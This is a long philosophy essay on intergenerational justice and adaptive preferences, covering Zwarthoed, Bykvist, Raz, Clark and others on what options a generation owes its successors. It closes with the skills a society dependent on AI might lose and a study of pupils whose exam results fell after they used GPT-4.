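Parents who mean to teach their children cheap preferences need a baseline for judging which preferences are cheap. Lippert-Rasmussen compares one generation with another. On his definition, your generation has more expensive preferences than mine if you would be less satisfied than I am with what I have, and I would be more satisfied than you are with what you have. Zwarthoed compares a generation's preferences with those it could have formed if its parents had raised it differently.

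Zwarthoed imagines a short generation and a tall one to show that the two comparisons can lead to different answers. Depending on how they grow up, short people could be fully satisfied with anything from one to seven pieces of bread a day, and tall people, who need more energy, with anything from five to ten. Suppose the short people grow up wanting four. Their preferences are cheap by Lippert-Rasmussen's comparison, because no upbringing could satisfy tall people with fewer than five. They are not cheap by Zwarthoed's, because the short people could have learned to be satisfied with one.

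Lippert-Rasmussen's comparison is useful for deciding whether a generation with costly needs should receive compensation at the expense of others. Zwarthoed's is more useful for deciding what to teach children, because parents can influence how much bread their children want but can't change how tall they are. Her comparison is also very demanding, since a school that has taught its pupils to want only two pieces of bread would have to teach them to want only one if one were enough.

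### Sunsets, advertisements and soma

Zwarthoed considers three objections to teaching cheap preferences. One, the Objective Good Objection, is that children might learn to want worthless things, such as a degraded environment. She admits that subjective welfarists can't accept this objection without giving up their view, but she thinks it often rests on confusing cheap with worthless. Watching sunsets costs almost nothing, and few people think it a waste of time. She also counts only preferences that survive clear thinking. This excludes preferring a bad diet merely because it is cheap, since nobody who foresaw the effect on their health would do so.

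This reply works better for food than for plastic trees, because someone can know everything about forests and still be glad to live without them. Gosseries and Meyer report that Bykvist therefore added the condition that people are better off for getting what they favour only if it merits concern. That would rule out worthless satisfactions, but someone would have to decide whether forests merit more concern than their plastic copies, and could not do so by appealing to a person's own preferences.

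The Autonomy Objection concerns how children acquire their preferences. An adult who learns to want less through character planning has chosen to do so, whereas children pick up tastes before they can choose them. Zwarthoed borrows the philosopher Matthew Clayton's distinction between autonomy as a precondition and autonomy as an end-state. If autonomy is a precondition, educators must not instil values in children at all. If it is an end-state, they may shape children's tastes as long as they also teach the skills to question those tastes later.

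Zwarthoed thinks only the end-state is possible for consumption. Every family gets its children used to certain food, clothes and toys, and advertisers influence them too. Research she cites found that children under eight do not understand that advertisements are meant to sell them things. Children whose parents don't teach them frugal tastes will therefore still learn their tastes from somebody else, and those tastes will probably be expensive.

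This argument is persuasive about toys. It also partly defends the ministry of education discussed earlier, since it allows the ministry to encourage pupils to be content with medical machines. But the ministry must also teach pupils how to question that contentment, whereas it designed the original curriculum to keep them from ever wanting to be doctors.

Conditioning pupils to want less would be a more reliable way to satisfy them. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, people are happy because "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get", and the drug soma relieves any unhappiness that remains. A welfarist who refuses to raise children this way has to show that it would make their lives less satisfying.

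Zwarthoed gives two arguments that it would. The first comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that autonomy suits societies in which technology, work and moral ideas keep changing, because people have to adjust. She concedes that this argument depends on the world continuing to change. The second is that people differ in personality, and those who can think for themselves can drop a taste that doesn't suit them. Without that ability, they may be unable to endorse the lives they lead.

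A clever enough educator could condition children to endorse their frugal tastes as well as to have them. Zwarthoed replies with the example of people who learn to like a vegan diet but later lose the ability to use plant protein efficiently. If their teachers have also made them ashamed to eat meat, they will stick to a diet that harms them. She also replies that parents, churches and companies will teach children many things besides frugality, some of them harmful. Children need to be able to question their religious or sexual upbringing, and conditioning strong enough to protect their frugality would probably damage that ability too.

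These replies give a welfarist a reason to avoid conditioning, but the reason depends on people sometimes having tastes that suit them badly. If an educator could know in advance which tastes would suit each child for life, and instil them without affecting anything else, Zwarthoed's case against conditioning would be much weaker.

### Saving for people who may change their minds

The Fairness Objection is that parents could live lavishly while training their children to live on little. Zwarthoed compares such parents to the Thénardiers in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, who live at ease while giving Cosette a harsh upbringing.

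Part of Zwarthoed's answer is that children learn from example. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs wrote that he deliberately wore a watch his children wouldn't be seen with and clothes his sons had outgrown. Parents who have to live frugally to convince their children will also consume less themselves. But Zwarthoed admits that it is uncertain how far children copy their elders, and that people who neither have children nor teach them could go on spending.

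Her main answer builds on the case against conditioning. Children will do better if they learn to think for themselves, but they may then revise their preferences, and some of the new ones will take more resources to satisfy. Being able to revise a preference is of little use if nothing is left to satisfy the new one. So the parents must leave more than the children's original, modest preferences require.

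In this argument, the limit on what the parents may use follows from the children's own satisfaction. That makes the argument attractive, because it doesn't depend on forests or human physicians being good for people who don't want them.

This limit may not restrict parents much, however. Suppose the parents in the earlier example have 200 units, and one child in ten returns to tastes that require 100 units while the rest stay at 40. The children then need an average of 46 units each, and the parents may use 154, only 6 fewer than before. Even if half the children revise their tastes, the average need is 70 and the parents may use 130. Zwarthoed accepts that parents who teach cheap preferences may save less than they otherwise would, since many children will probably stay frugal. She also points out that people revise their preferences all the time without a millionaire's fortune. But anyone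 who sympathised with Cosette may feel that a split of 130 to 70 does not answer the complaint.

Averages are misleading for things that can't be divided. If one child in a hundred will want to practise medicine, the parents still have to keep a whole medical tradition, including teachers, patients willing to see a beginner, and enough students to make a class. The argument could therefore require a large expense for very few people, or require nothing if the burden on everyone else outweighs those few people's satisfaction. Zwarthoed proposes that later people should have adequate options, a standard she takes from Raz, rather than trying to settle such cases by adding up chances. She leaves the practical details to further research.

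### If nobody changes their mind

Parents who want to save as little as possible can exploit the revision argument. The better schools teach contentment, the fewer children will revise what they want, and the less the parents must leave. The parents needn't condition anyone. The lessons may be honest, and pupils who can reason well may look around at a comfortable society and see no reason to want anything else.

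If we know that no one will ever change their mind, a welfarist has no obvious reason to save anything in case someone does. For a subjective welfarist, being able to change one's mind without ever doing so is good only for people who want that ability, and children can learn not to care about that either. If the ability is good for them regardless, some things are good for people whether or not they want them, and step 1 of the objection is false.

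In practice we never know that nobody will revise their preferences. The girls in Indian villages raised their ambitions within a few years of seeing a woman lead the council, and a forecaster who had interviewed them beforehand might well have predicted no change. This uncertainty is a good reason to save something, though it weakens with each generation that doesn't ask for what its predecessors saved.

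The Indian girls also had an example in front of them, which the granddaughter lacks. Zwarthoed's vegans will notice that their diet makes them feel unwell. If machines cure all the granddaughter's illnesses, she will have no symptom to suggest that she might have been happier as a physician. She may reason very well about the lives she knows of and never consider that one, just as the young fishers on the Yangtze could have reasoned well without ever thinking of the paddlefish. When she does revise her preferences, she may only come to want better machines.

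So besides clear thinking and spare resources, the argument needs someone to keep alternatives visible, for instance by continuing to run a few hospitals with human physicians, or at least by preserving records vivid enough to make a reader curious. If parents leave only money, later people can spend it only on what they happen to think of, and it can't bring back an extinct animal. By choosing which examples to preserve, parents also influence how their children will revise what they want. That influence is hard to avoid, so the revision argument doesn't free parents from judging what is worth wanting.

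### Whose preferences should compare the two worlds?

In the original table, each population rates its own world 8. People from the wide world rate the narrow one 4, and people from the narrow world rate the wide one 6.

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, examines the same problem within one life. He imagines a philosopher who can take a job in Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he chooses. If the granddaughter would exist in either world, she is in the same position. Bykvist argues that each possible self should judge only the life it leads. On his view, we compare the ratings she would give the wide and narrow worlds if she lived in them, which are both 8, and ignore what either self thinks of the other's life.

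His reason is that people's rankings can conflict with how they feel about their own lives. Imagine a scale on which a positive number means that someone likes a life and a negative number means that she dislikes it. These numbers are invented, but they follow a pattern Bykvist uses.

| | A life with demanding tastes | A life with modest tastes |
|---|---|---|
| How she rates each life if brought up to be demanding | −2 | −4 |
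| How she rates each life if brought up to be modest | 8 | 6 |

Suppose a girl would rank a demanding life above a modest one however she was raised, but would dislike the demanding life if she led it and would like the modest one. If only her rankings count, we should give her the demanding life, even though she would dislike it. Gosseries and Meyer report that Bykvist's 2009 chapter makes this point about whole populations. On a theory that counts only preferences between lives, an outcome in which everyone hates their life can be better than one in which everyone loves theirs.

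Bykvist's answer avoids that result, but it lets parents raise their children's score simply by teaching them preferences that are easier to satisfy. What anyone in the wide world would have thought of the narrow one no longer counts. Bykvist says that his 2007 theory doesn't deal with creating and satisfying new desires, which is exactly what these parents are doing.

We could also count the older generation's 4. The physician may want her descendants to be able to practise medicine even if they don't want to, just as Bykvist wants to be honest in future even if he stops caring about honesty. But her preference is about other people's lives, and Zwarthoed excludes such preferences. If we counted it, we would also have to count a grandfather's wish that his descendants keep to his religion.

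Generations may use the scale differently, so Zwarthoed suggests that overlapping generations could agree on a common one by imagining how it feels to have each other's preferences satisfied. Each generation could then do the same with the next. This might show that the granddaughter's 8 really is as good as the physician's, but it would not show that each of them should judge only her own world.

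In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposes a way to rank two states when the people adapted to each prefer their own. He grants that we can't compare such states directly. Instead, he asks whether a person whose tastes keep adapting could get from one to the other through changes that each look like an improvement by her tastes at the time.

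Suppose there is also a middle world, in which machines do nearly all the diagnosing but a few physicians still practice medicine. The ratings for it are invented.

| | Wide world | Middle world | Narrow world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone adapted to the wide world | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Someone adapted to the middle world | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Someone adapted to the narrow world | 6 | 7 | 8 |

A person used to the wide world would refuse to go straight to the narrow one. But she would welcome the middle world and, once used to that, the narrow one. She would then welcome no change that led back to the wide world, so on von Weizsäcker's approach the narrow world ranks above it. With different ratings for the middle world, the welcome changes might lead only from the narrow world to the wide one, and the wide world would rank higher.

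Von Weizsäcker proved that this method gives a consistent ranking under certain conditions, one of which is that people always prefer having more of every good. If preferences are adaptive, a series of improvements never leads back to where it began, and we can give every state *x* a number *V*(*x*), so that *V*(*y*) is higher than *V*(*x*) exactly when a person adapted to *x* could reach *y* by improvements. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), he argued that improvements avoid going in circles only if preferences are adaptive. Elster's traveller, who always prefers the city he isn't in, could go back and forth between London and Paris, and each move would be an improvement.

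The ranking can count against a narrower world even if its inhabitants are content. In the bay that lost half its large fish in each working life, every generation saw the stock fall and presumably thought this was a change for the worse. Unless the fishers got something they valued more in exchange, the depleted bay did not result from a series of improvements, even if the last generation was happy with it. Machines that people welcomed at every stage would count as a series of improvements.

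But von Weizsäcker's model describes one person whose tastes respond to what she consumes. He sketches an extension to several people who influence one another, but not to a succession of generations. The granddaughter never approved any of the changes, since she grew up with tastes that already fitted the last one. The model also leaves out schools that alter tastes directly. If a ministry could teach people in the narrow world to long for the wide one, and then teach them to long for the narrow one once they got there, it could bring them back to where they started with their approval at every step.

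The ranking also leaves out what people would think of the whole sequence of changes. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people only partly foresee how their tastes will change. If the physician had known that the middle world would lead to the narrow one, which she rated at 4, she might have turned down the first machine.

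## Which options are owed to people who will not ask for them?

Bykvist and von Weizsäcker both rank worlds by the preferences of the people who live in them. Barry wanted a standard that required more than later people's contentment, and in *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice* he chose the opportunity to live what one considers a good life. It can be fair for people to end up with less than others because of their own choices, but nobody chooses the state of the planet they inherit. So Barry thought later people should have the chance to live as well as we do, but that they must bear the consequences themselves if they waste what they inherit or let their numbers grow until it runs short.

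Barry thought any good life would require enough food, clean water, housing, health care and education. He also wanted later people to be able to live in a world that had not entirely subordinated nature to consumer satisfaction, with some mountains free of strip mines and ski slopes. This is hard to reconcile with his refusal to choose on their behalf, since a mountain without ski slopes suits hikers better than skiers. To justify keeping some mountains unspoiled, he needed to show that a world with such mountains offers more opportunity than one without them, and he conceded that this would take more work.

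### Measuring opportunity

A generation that lets birds die out removes the option of watching them, but it may create other options with the money it saves. Zwarthoed imagines people who have lost the golden-cheeked warbler, a songbird, and gained a vaccine against colds. We can't say whether they have more or less opportunity until we know how to measure it. Barry considered two measures and found both inadequate.

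One way to decide which options are owed is to count them, but a count treats the choice between brushing your teeth before or after a shower as equal to the choice between becoming a nurse or a nun. Sen pointed out that, by this measure, three options a person considers bad, terrible and disastrous give her as much opportunity as three she considers good, excellent and incomparable. An extra option can even leave a person worse off. For example, a shop assistant who becomes free to work on Sundays may find that her employer now expects it. And if we only count options, we have no reason to object to the Plastic Trees World, provided that its engineers add at least as many options as the extinctions removed.

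The other measure values a set of options by the one the person likes best. On this measure, a woman who can live in a city, a village or a forest, and prefers the city, loses nothing when the village and the forest disappear. Future people whose preferences have adapted will prefer what they have, so their favourite option will always be available. This measure of opportunity is therefore just a measure of preference satisfaction, which Barry had already rejected.

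The argument for keeping several options as insurance against unknown tastes also fails if tastes adapt. Suppose a planner expects half of later people to prefer real forests and half to prefer plastic ones, and each person's satisfaction is 8 with the kind they prefer and 4 with the other. If the planner leaves only plastic forests, average satisfaction is 6. If she leaves both, it is 8, so she should keep real forests as long as the resources they require would raise average satisfaction by less than two points if used elsewhere. But if everyone who grows up among plastic trees comes to prefer them, leaving only plastic forests also gives an average of 8, and keeping real ones as insurance wastes those resources.

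*Preserving value in the face of climate change* (Westeren 2025) defends a version of the insurance argument based on option value. In investment theory, this is the value of postponing an irreversible decision in case new information turns up. Letting a species die out is such a decision, and we might later learn that people would have treasured the species. Westeren doubts that preferences adapt completely. Under repressive regimes, many people go on valuing what the authorities have banned, and often suffer greatly for it.

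Dissidents can hope to regain what they have lost, though, while nobody can hope for an extinct species to return. Westeren replies to this objection that if preferences did adapt completely, enormous losses would not be bad in terms of preference satisfaction, which he finds absurd. But defenders of contented successors accept that conclusion, so the fact that others find it absurd is no evidence about how far people adapt.

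Westeren also suggests that later people might discover that something had been valuable all along, whatever anyone preferred. This is a good reason to keep a forest, since people can hardly discover the value of one they have never seen. But subjective welfarists deny that things can be valuable regardless of people's preferences, at least for a person's own well-being. The insurance argument therefore works only for those who already reject step 1 of the objection or think that forests matter for some other reason.

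### The pit and the island

Raz's account of autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) provides a reason to leave people options regardless of what they will want. An autonomous person is partly the author of her own life, which she shapes through successive decisions. To do this, she needs the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, freedom from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options.

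Raz uses two imaginary people to explain what makes options adequate. The Man in the Pit is trapped there for the rest of his life. He has enough food and isn't in pain, but all he can decide is whether to eat now or later, or whether to scratch his left ear. The Hounded Woman shares a small island with a dangerous animal that wants to eat her. Her decisions are momentous, but they all concern staying alive. Adequate options must therefore let a person decide large matters as well as small ones, and must leave her free to think about something besides protecting the life she has.

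Someone born in Raz's pit might be perfectly content, enjoying the choice of when to sleep and never wondering what was above him. On Raz's account he would still lack autonomy, so his contentment would not show that he had all he needed. We may pity the Man in the Pit partly because he fell in and remembers the world outside. For someone born there, we have to rely on the claim that autonomy is good even for people who have never wanted it. That is a value judgement, like the claim that people need forests, though it leaves them far more room to decide how to live.

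Adequate options must also be varied. A person who can choose only among jobs at fifty call centres has many options but little variety. Raz's test is whether people can, over a lifetime, exercise "all the capacities human beings have an innate drive to exercise", and are also free to leave any of them undeveloped. People have a drive to move around, use their bodies, stimulate their senses, engage their imagination and affections, and occupy their minds. Different cultures provide for these capacities in different ways, so we can use the test to compare generations without requiring any of them to live like its ancestors.

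### Do people need living things?

Davradou and Wood (2000) suggested in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* that Raz's requirement of adequate options justifies environmental conservation in general. Zwarthoed later applied this requirement to the harder case of her Plastic Trees World.

Nobody in the Plastic Trees World is harassed, and people there still make decisions about careers and families. Today's bird-watchers could not live by their most cherished values without birds, but later people would probably form other plans. Zwarthoed thinks it unreasonable to expect each generation to keep every way of life that anyone once valued. Her argument therefore depends on variety, and the Plastic Trees World seems at first to have enough of it. Its people can exercise in gyms, stimulate their senses with computer games, and occupy their minds with mathematics.

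Zwarthoed then asks whether Raz's test requires that people be able to develop each capacity fully or only sufficiently. Zwarthoed adopts the full standard because Raz thought an autonomous person should be able to choose a life of full self-development, though he didn't think people ought to choose it. A world without living things fails this standard if contact with nature contributes something to people's development that nothing else can.

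Her evidence comes from psychology. In one study, students proofread better after spending time in a nature reserve than after spending time in a city or relaxing in a man-made setting. But she acknowledges that designers might be able to build places with the same effect once they knew what caused it. The effect might also depend on liking nature, in which case people who had adapted to plastic trees would miss out on nothing.

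Zwarthoed finds the research on learning and personal development more promising. Outdoors, people can easily tell what they control from what they don't. A hiker knows she can walk to the next valley and can't stop the rain, whereas someone looking for a job may never know whether a rejection was her own fault. Trees and rivers also don't judge people, which may help them build self-esteem. Children can name and classify a great variety of species, and feel wonder at some and fear of others. Zwarthoed says the case for such effects on children rests on limited evidence and some theorising.

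Many of these benefits would survive the extinctions. Zwarthoed's imagined world still has its sky, seas and soil, so people there could walk up a bare mountain and get caught in the rain. Only the benefits of meeting a great variety of species would certainly disappear. These studies also couldn't have tested her claim directly, because they compare people who have more or less contact with nature, all of whom live in a world full of living things.

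Zwarthoed therefore adds an argument that she presents as speculation. Living things are complex, and mostly nobody designed them. Without them, people would find complexity only in minerals and in what other people had made. This seems right but incomplete, because the people of the Plastic Trees World could still study human bodies, which are complex living things that nobody designed.

She also considers the objection that if nature develops people's capacities, country people should be ahead of city people, but their educational results are generally worse. She answers that exams mainly measure cognitive skills, and that nature can make a distinctive contribution without being the only thing that matters. She concludes that living things are likely to belong to an adequate range of options, but does not claim that everyone without them would lack autonomy.

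Much of the argument depends on the full standard, which could require a great deal besides trees. Perhaps nobody can develop their musical imagination to the full without hearing a symphony orchestra, or their courage without a dangerous sea to sail. Zwarthoed recognises that the standard may require more saving than a generation can fairly bear, but she leaves that problem to a theory of how generations should share the burden.

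She limits what people must preserve. They needn't keep locust swarms or the virus that causes AIDS, because an adequate range of options must allow people to survive. They needn't keep wilderness either, since even a pot plant grows partly in its own way. But people would soon get bored in a world with only pot plants.

A cheaper plan would be to cut down the trees and store their seeds, so that anyone who later wanted a forest could plant one. Zwarthoed objects that choosing to visit a forest is different from choosing to grow one without ever having seen a tree. People who grew up without trees would have the option of planting a forest, but they would be unlikely to use it because they may not think it worth the effort.

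### Impossible and merely out of fashion

Zwarthoed's argument would fail if psychologists found that people can develop fully without any contact with living things, but an argument by the philosopher Britta Clark would not. In *Neutrality, nature, and intergenerational justice*, Clark (2020) stipulates that the people of Barry's world have an adequate set of options, fair institutions, and technology that meets all their basic needs. She calls it the Horrible World and asks whether leaving it to later people would be unjust.

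She argues that it would not under the leading liberal theories. These theories are neutral, meaning they don't favour one view of the good life over another. Rawls measures people's shares in primary goods, which are useful for almost any plan of life. If he had measured them in basketballs, he would have treated people who dislike basketball as if they had less of a claim to live in their own way. Forests are like basketballs in this respect, because many people have no use for them and some would do better building on the land.

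The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took the same approach to a dispute over a dam that threatened a small fish called the snail darter. He thought the developers and the environmentalists had equally legitimate preferences, and that a democratic procedure should decide between them. Rawls thought the state could pay to protect nature, but only if all or nearly all citizens agreed.

Clark finds liberal writing about later generations no more helpful. Rawls required each generation to save enough for its successors to maintain just institutions, which the people of the Horrible World have. Other theorists would give everyone a fair share of "ecological space", roughly the productive land and water needed to supply a person's resources and absorb their waste. But a generation could keep within its share and still destroy every forest and river that anyone's way of life depended on.

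Citizens who love forests may not save them by voting, as liberals might hope. Clark imagines a fair society with a 100-acre forest. One year its citizens vote to clear an acre for a basketball factory, and the next year another for a museum. Eventually only 50 acres are left, although no single vote was unjust. She quotes the political theorist Elizabeth Ellis, who observed that developers win permanently, whereas conservationists win only for the time being. If citizens vote every year on clearing one acre of the 100-acre forest, and conservationists win nine times out of ten, the forest will still be gone after about a thousand years. If they win half the votes, it will last about two hundred.

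This pattern holds only if nobody replants, and sometimes people do. Westeren recalls a poem in which Gerard Manley Hopkins mourned a row of poplars felled beside the Thames near Oxford in the nineteenth century. Hopkins wrote that "after-comers cannot guess the beauty been", but people have since replanted the poplars twice, and anyone can see them. Clark's claim is more secure for extinct species, eroded soil and islands under rising seas. She adds that baselines shift, so people who have only known 50 acres will have little wish to restore the rest.

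Liberals also expect many ways of life to die out, as people try different ones and find some better than others. Nobody today can make a career of being a samurai, and few people would call this an injustice. Clark therefore has to explain why birdwatching is different. Someone who wants to live as a samurai can have a sword made, learn to use it and try to persuade others to join in. He will seem odd and probably won't get far, but he can meaningfully try. Someone in the Horrible World who wants to watch birds can't begin, just as a person today who wants to live among dinosaurs can't.

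Unlike the samurai's way of life, which has become impractical, the birdwatcher's has become impossible. Liberals favoured neutrality because they wanted people to design their own lives. If a generation destroys what some ways of life physically require, it decides which lives its successors can lead. Clark concludes that justice forbids this, though it allows ways of life to fall out of fashion. She doesn't claim that nature lovers live better than anyone else, or that everybody needs a forest. Some ways of life depend on a particular place. Members of the Zuni tribe want to maintain their relationship with their ancestral land around Bears Ears in Utah, and canyons elsewhere could not replace it.

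On this view, even a unanimous vote can be unjust if later generations cannot reverse its effects. If everyone alive agreed to give up space travel and build basketball courts instead, their descendants could resume it, but they could not restore the last wild land after it was developed. A generation can also enjoy its beaches throughout its lifetime while causing the sea to rise over them afterwards, so that only later people lose a way of life.

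Clark's argument doesn't depend on whether the successors are content. It covers anything people "do or might value", and someone who has never seen a bird might still come to value birds. But as with Zwarthoed's argument about revised preferences, a critic could ask why an option matters if nobody will ever want it. Clark can answer that once earlier people have destroyed everything a way of life requires, later people can't decide for themselves whether to live that way.

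The samurai example is less convenient than it looks. Historical samurai served lords and held a high social rank, and a man who practises with a sword in modern Osaka does neither. If he still counts as pursuing the samurai's way of life, perhaps watching virtual birds counts as birdwatching. Clark anticipates a similar objection but doesn't settle it, because she gives no full account of what makes a pursuit impossible. Perhaps the best test is whether people could restore a way of life if enough of them wanted to. They could in principle rebuild a society with lords and warriors, but they can't bring back an extinct bird species, however many of them want to. If scientists learned to revive extinct species, some of these losses would count as restorable too.

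Clark's distinction also blurs if a loss counts as irreversible because people no longer care to reverse it, as it does when she mentions those who are used to 50 acres. By that standard, the samurai's way of life is irreversibly gone too, since hardly anyone wants it back. To keep the distinction, she would have to rely on physical losses alone.

### The options we have lost ourselves

We too have inherited a world with fewer options in some respects. Hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon, which once crossed North America in flocks large enough to darken the sky. Most people never think about it, and few of those who do would say that the hunters wronged them personally. If we have no complaint about the pigeon, it is hard to see why later people should have one about what we destroy.

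The economist Wilfred Beckerman made a similar argument against strict conservationists. Hormio (2017) reports in *Climate change mitigation, sustainability and non-substitutability* his observation that about 98 percent of all species that have ever existed are already extinct. He thought nobody could justify spending vast resources to save every one of several million beetle species while much of the world was desperately poor. His point about cost is more relevant than his figure, because most of those species died out before there were humans who could be responsible.

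People also can't avoid closing options. Hormio quotes the philosopher Ramon Lemos, who called this "an inescapable fact of life" and added that civilisation frees later generations from limits that earlier ones faced. She thinks some options should go, and that we should eradicate malaria or AIDS for ever if we could. Raz went further and held that access to bad options adds nothing to the value of autonomy. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that this is too strong, and the philosopher Steven Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people may need immoral options to have an adequate range. If so, a generation should hesitate to close an option for its successors merely because it disapproves.

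Our silence about the passenger pigeon is weak evidence that we lost nothing, just like young Yangtze fishers' silence about the paddlefish. Someone could read everything about the pigeon, sincerely regret its extinction, and still decide that modern medicine more than makes up for it. That considered judgement would carry much more weight than the silence of people who have never thought about the matter.

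But the hunters didn't kill the pigeons to pay for medicine. A gain can justify a loss that was needed to achieve it, but it seems a poor excuse for a loss that people could easily have avoided. According to Hormio, Barry argued in 1991 that paying to make a dangerous road junction safer, and so saving two lives a year, doesn't entitle someone to shoot one motorist a year. He also said that this argument did not apply to using up resources. No generation can leave every mineral in the ground, so it can only choose whether to compensate for depleting them.

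An analogy from the economist Talbot Page's *Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity* (1982) helps to show when compensation is enough. You borrow a friend's house for a month. You could replace the food you ate, mow the lawn and do the laundry, or you could leave everything as it is and put some money on the table for your friend to use as she likes. Page favours restoring things, at least for the stock of natural resources that each generation passes on. Money would be fine for the rice and the beer, because your friend can buy more, but much less satisfactory if you had burned her only photographs of her grandmother. The analogy is imperfect because the house belongs to your friend, whereas each generation has some claim to the planet.

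### How much would each standard require?

The two accounts based on autonomy and neutrality give different answers about particular losses.

| What later people lack | Owed, if people must have adequate options? | Owed, if no way of life may become impossible? |
|---|---|---|
| All living plants and animals | Probably | Yes |
| One species of bird among many | No | Only if watching that species is a way of life |
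| A canyon that was sacred to their ancestors | No, if they have enough other options | Yes |
| A society with a place for samurai | No | No |
| Living trees, where a vault still holds the seeds | Probably | Perhaps not |

Zwarthoed's answer explains why we don't feel wronged by the extinction of the passenger pigeon. We can watch other birds, and our lives have enough variety without it. But each generation could use the same reasoning to let another species die out, and each would be right that the remaining options were adequate until very few were left.

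Wall argues that adequacy demands much more than people usually suppose, and that there is no plausible case for giving every member of a society an adequate range of options. If we can't owe that to everyone alive now, we can hardly owe it to everyone who will ever live. He also argues that people need some stability around them to be autonomous, which is hard to reconcile with readily welcoming technological and cultural change. A generation that took this seriously might have to slow some of the inventions that would have given its successors new options.

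How much Clark's principle requires depends on how narrowly we describe a way of life. It requires almost nothing if "being outside" counts as one, since people could hardly make that impossible, but it requires protecting every ski resort if skiing on real snow at one particular resort counts. Clark thinks the right description is somewhere in between but doesn't say where. She can at least answer Beckerman about the beetles, because losing most beetle species would make few if any ways of life impossible. But when people can save only one of a sacred canyon and the last river with salmon, her principle forbids both losses and doesn't help them choose.

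Westeren recommends keeping examples that differ as much as possible, such as a chalk cliff and a steppe, and that are spread around the world so people can reach them. Keeping a second, similar steppe is worth less, and keeping the last of its kind is worth the most. This approach would have given the hunters a reason to spare some pigeons without requiring them to stop hunting altogether.

Under his Trusteeship Principle, people should give the generation with the least autonomy as much autonomy as they can, unless their own generation would have to give up too much of its own. They decide how much is too much, as trustees for people who can't yet speak for themselves. This arrangement favors the trustees because the beneficiaries can never dismiss them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, power between the living and those who will live later is permanently one-sided.

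One remedy is to appoint someone to represent later people. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises the government and holds public bodies to account. But a commissioner responsible only for later people's satisfaction could honestly report that they would be happy with plastic trees. Westeren therefore thinks that such representatives should defend people's interest in having diverse options as well as their welfare.

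Hormio sets a minimum that is easier to defend. Whatever else people use up, they must preserve the natural systems that support life, such as a stable climate and clean drinking water, because nothing can replace them. This covers the most dangerous losses without requiring people to save every species. It also doesn't depend on guesses about what later people will want, since they will need water whatever they prefer. But it gives no reason to object to the Plastic Trees World, where, by assumption, machines do what those natural systems did.

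The seed vault gives people the option of a forest without putting one in front of them. If it holds enough seed to grow a forest, it may satisfy Clark's principle where trees are concerned, because anyone who wanted a forest could plant one. Zwarthoed would want some of the trees left standing. The vault needs only a small building and a reliable freezer, but it may sit unopened for centuries. A standing forest takes up land that people could farm or build on, and each generation would have to keep giving up that land so that the next could experience trees and find out whether they liked them.

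## What might go unmissed in a world that depends on AI?

The granddaughter, too, would need to see people practise medicine to find out whether she wanted to be a physician, for instance in a clinic where they still diagnose without machines. Much of what a society could lose by depending on AI is practical skill, which can't be stored in a vault as seeds can.

### Four options and what it would take to restore them

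People could lose the option of practising a skill unaided, such as medical diagnosis. People learn to diagnose from others and by seeing patients, so reviving the skill would take teachers, students and years of practice, and the teachers would be dying out. Reviving it might also be wrong, even if plenty of students wanted to learn. If machines diagnose better than beginners, a hospital that lets a beginner work alone puts patients at risk.

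Another ability that might go unmissed is judging a machine's work. An editor can judge a novel without being able to write one, but she has to know enough to recognise a bad chapter. Some mistakes are obvious, as when a bridge falls down, but a patient can't tell from a clean report whether the machine overlooked a tumour. This loss is hard to reverse because people who can't judge the work can't easily tell that they need to learn. They may use a second machine to check the first, but it may have the same faults.

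A country could also gradually lose the ability to govern without AI by not replacing officials who retire and by passing rules too complicated for anyone to apply by hand. To go back, it would have to simplify its laws and train thousands of people while still paying pensions every month, and its ministers would probably rely on AI to judge whether this was feasible.

The last option is living without AI as an intermediary, for instance finding a job, a flat or a partner without a system choosing what one sees. One person can refuse to use such a system, but she can't bring back the arrangements it replaced. For example, someone who gives up her mobile phone today will find few public telephones. The option returns only if many people go back together. Like the samurai's way of life, it would still be physically possible but no longer practical.

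### Pupils who did worse and didn't notice

Researchers have begun to test whether people notice when AI weakens a skill. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised it and then sat an exam without books or laptops.

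Each class was randomly assigned one of three ways to practise. One group had only their textbooks and notes. A second group also had a chat program built on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. A third group had a version of the program whose instructions included the correct solutions and teachers' advice, and told it to give hints but not answers.

Pupils with the plain program scored 48 percent higher in practice than those with only books, but 17 percent lower in the exam. The average exam score with only books was about 32 out of 100, so the program lowered its users' scores by roughly five points. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127 percent higher in practice than those with only books, and about the same in the exam.

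After each exam, the researchers asked the pupils how much they had learned and how well they had done. Those who had used the plain program gave much the same answers as the textbook group. Those who had used the hint-giving version thought they had done better in the exam, though they hadn't. Both groups were also willing to give up more exam time than the textbook group in return for AI help. The difference was nearly four minutes for pupils who had used the hint-giving version and about two minutes for those who had used the plain program, even though the plain program had set them back.

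The pupils may have sensed some loss, since those with the plain program rated their learning very slightly lower, though the difference could be due to chance. Bastani and colleagues point out that people also misjudge their own learning without AI. But anyone relying on these pupils to report a loss would have concluded there was none.

Pupils using the plain program most often just asked it for the answer, and it was right only about half the time. Its errors don't seem to explain the exam results, because pupils did not do clearly worse on exam questions that resembled the ones it had got wrong. Bastani and colleagues think it more likely that pupils had relied on the program instead of thinking for themselves. Pupils also trusted it too much. The researchers' estimates imply that on problems where its reasoning was always faulty, its users did worse during practice than pupils who had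 only books, even though both groups had the same books.

These pupils are more like the granddaughter than the physician, because they had failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one they had.

The results with the hint-giving version suggest that the program's design matters a great deal. Other researchers have reported benefits. Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025), in *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, used GPT-4 to run interactive homework sessions for high-school students learning English. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that AI mentoring can help disadvantaged students manage their own learning if it is not allowed to do the work for them.

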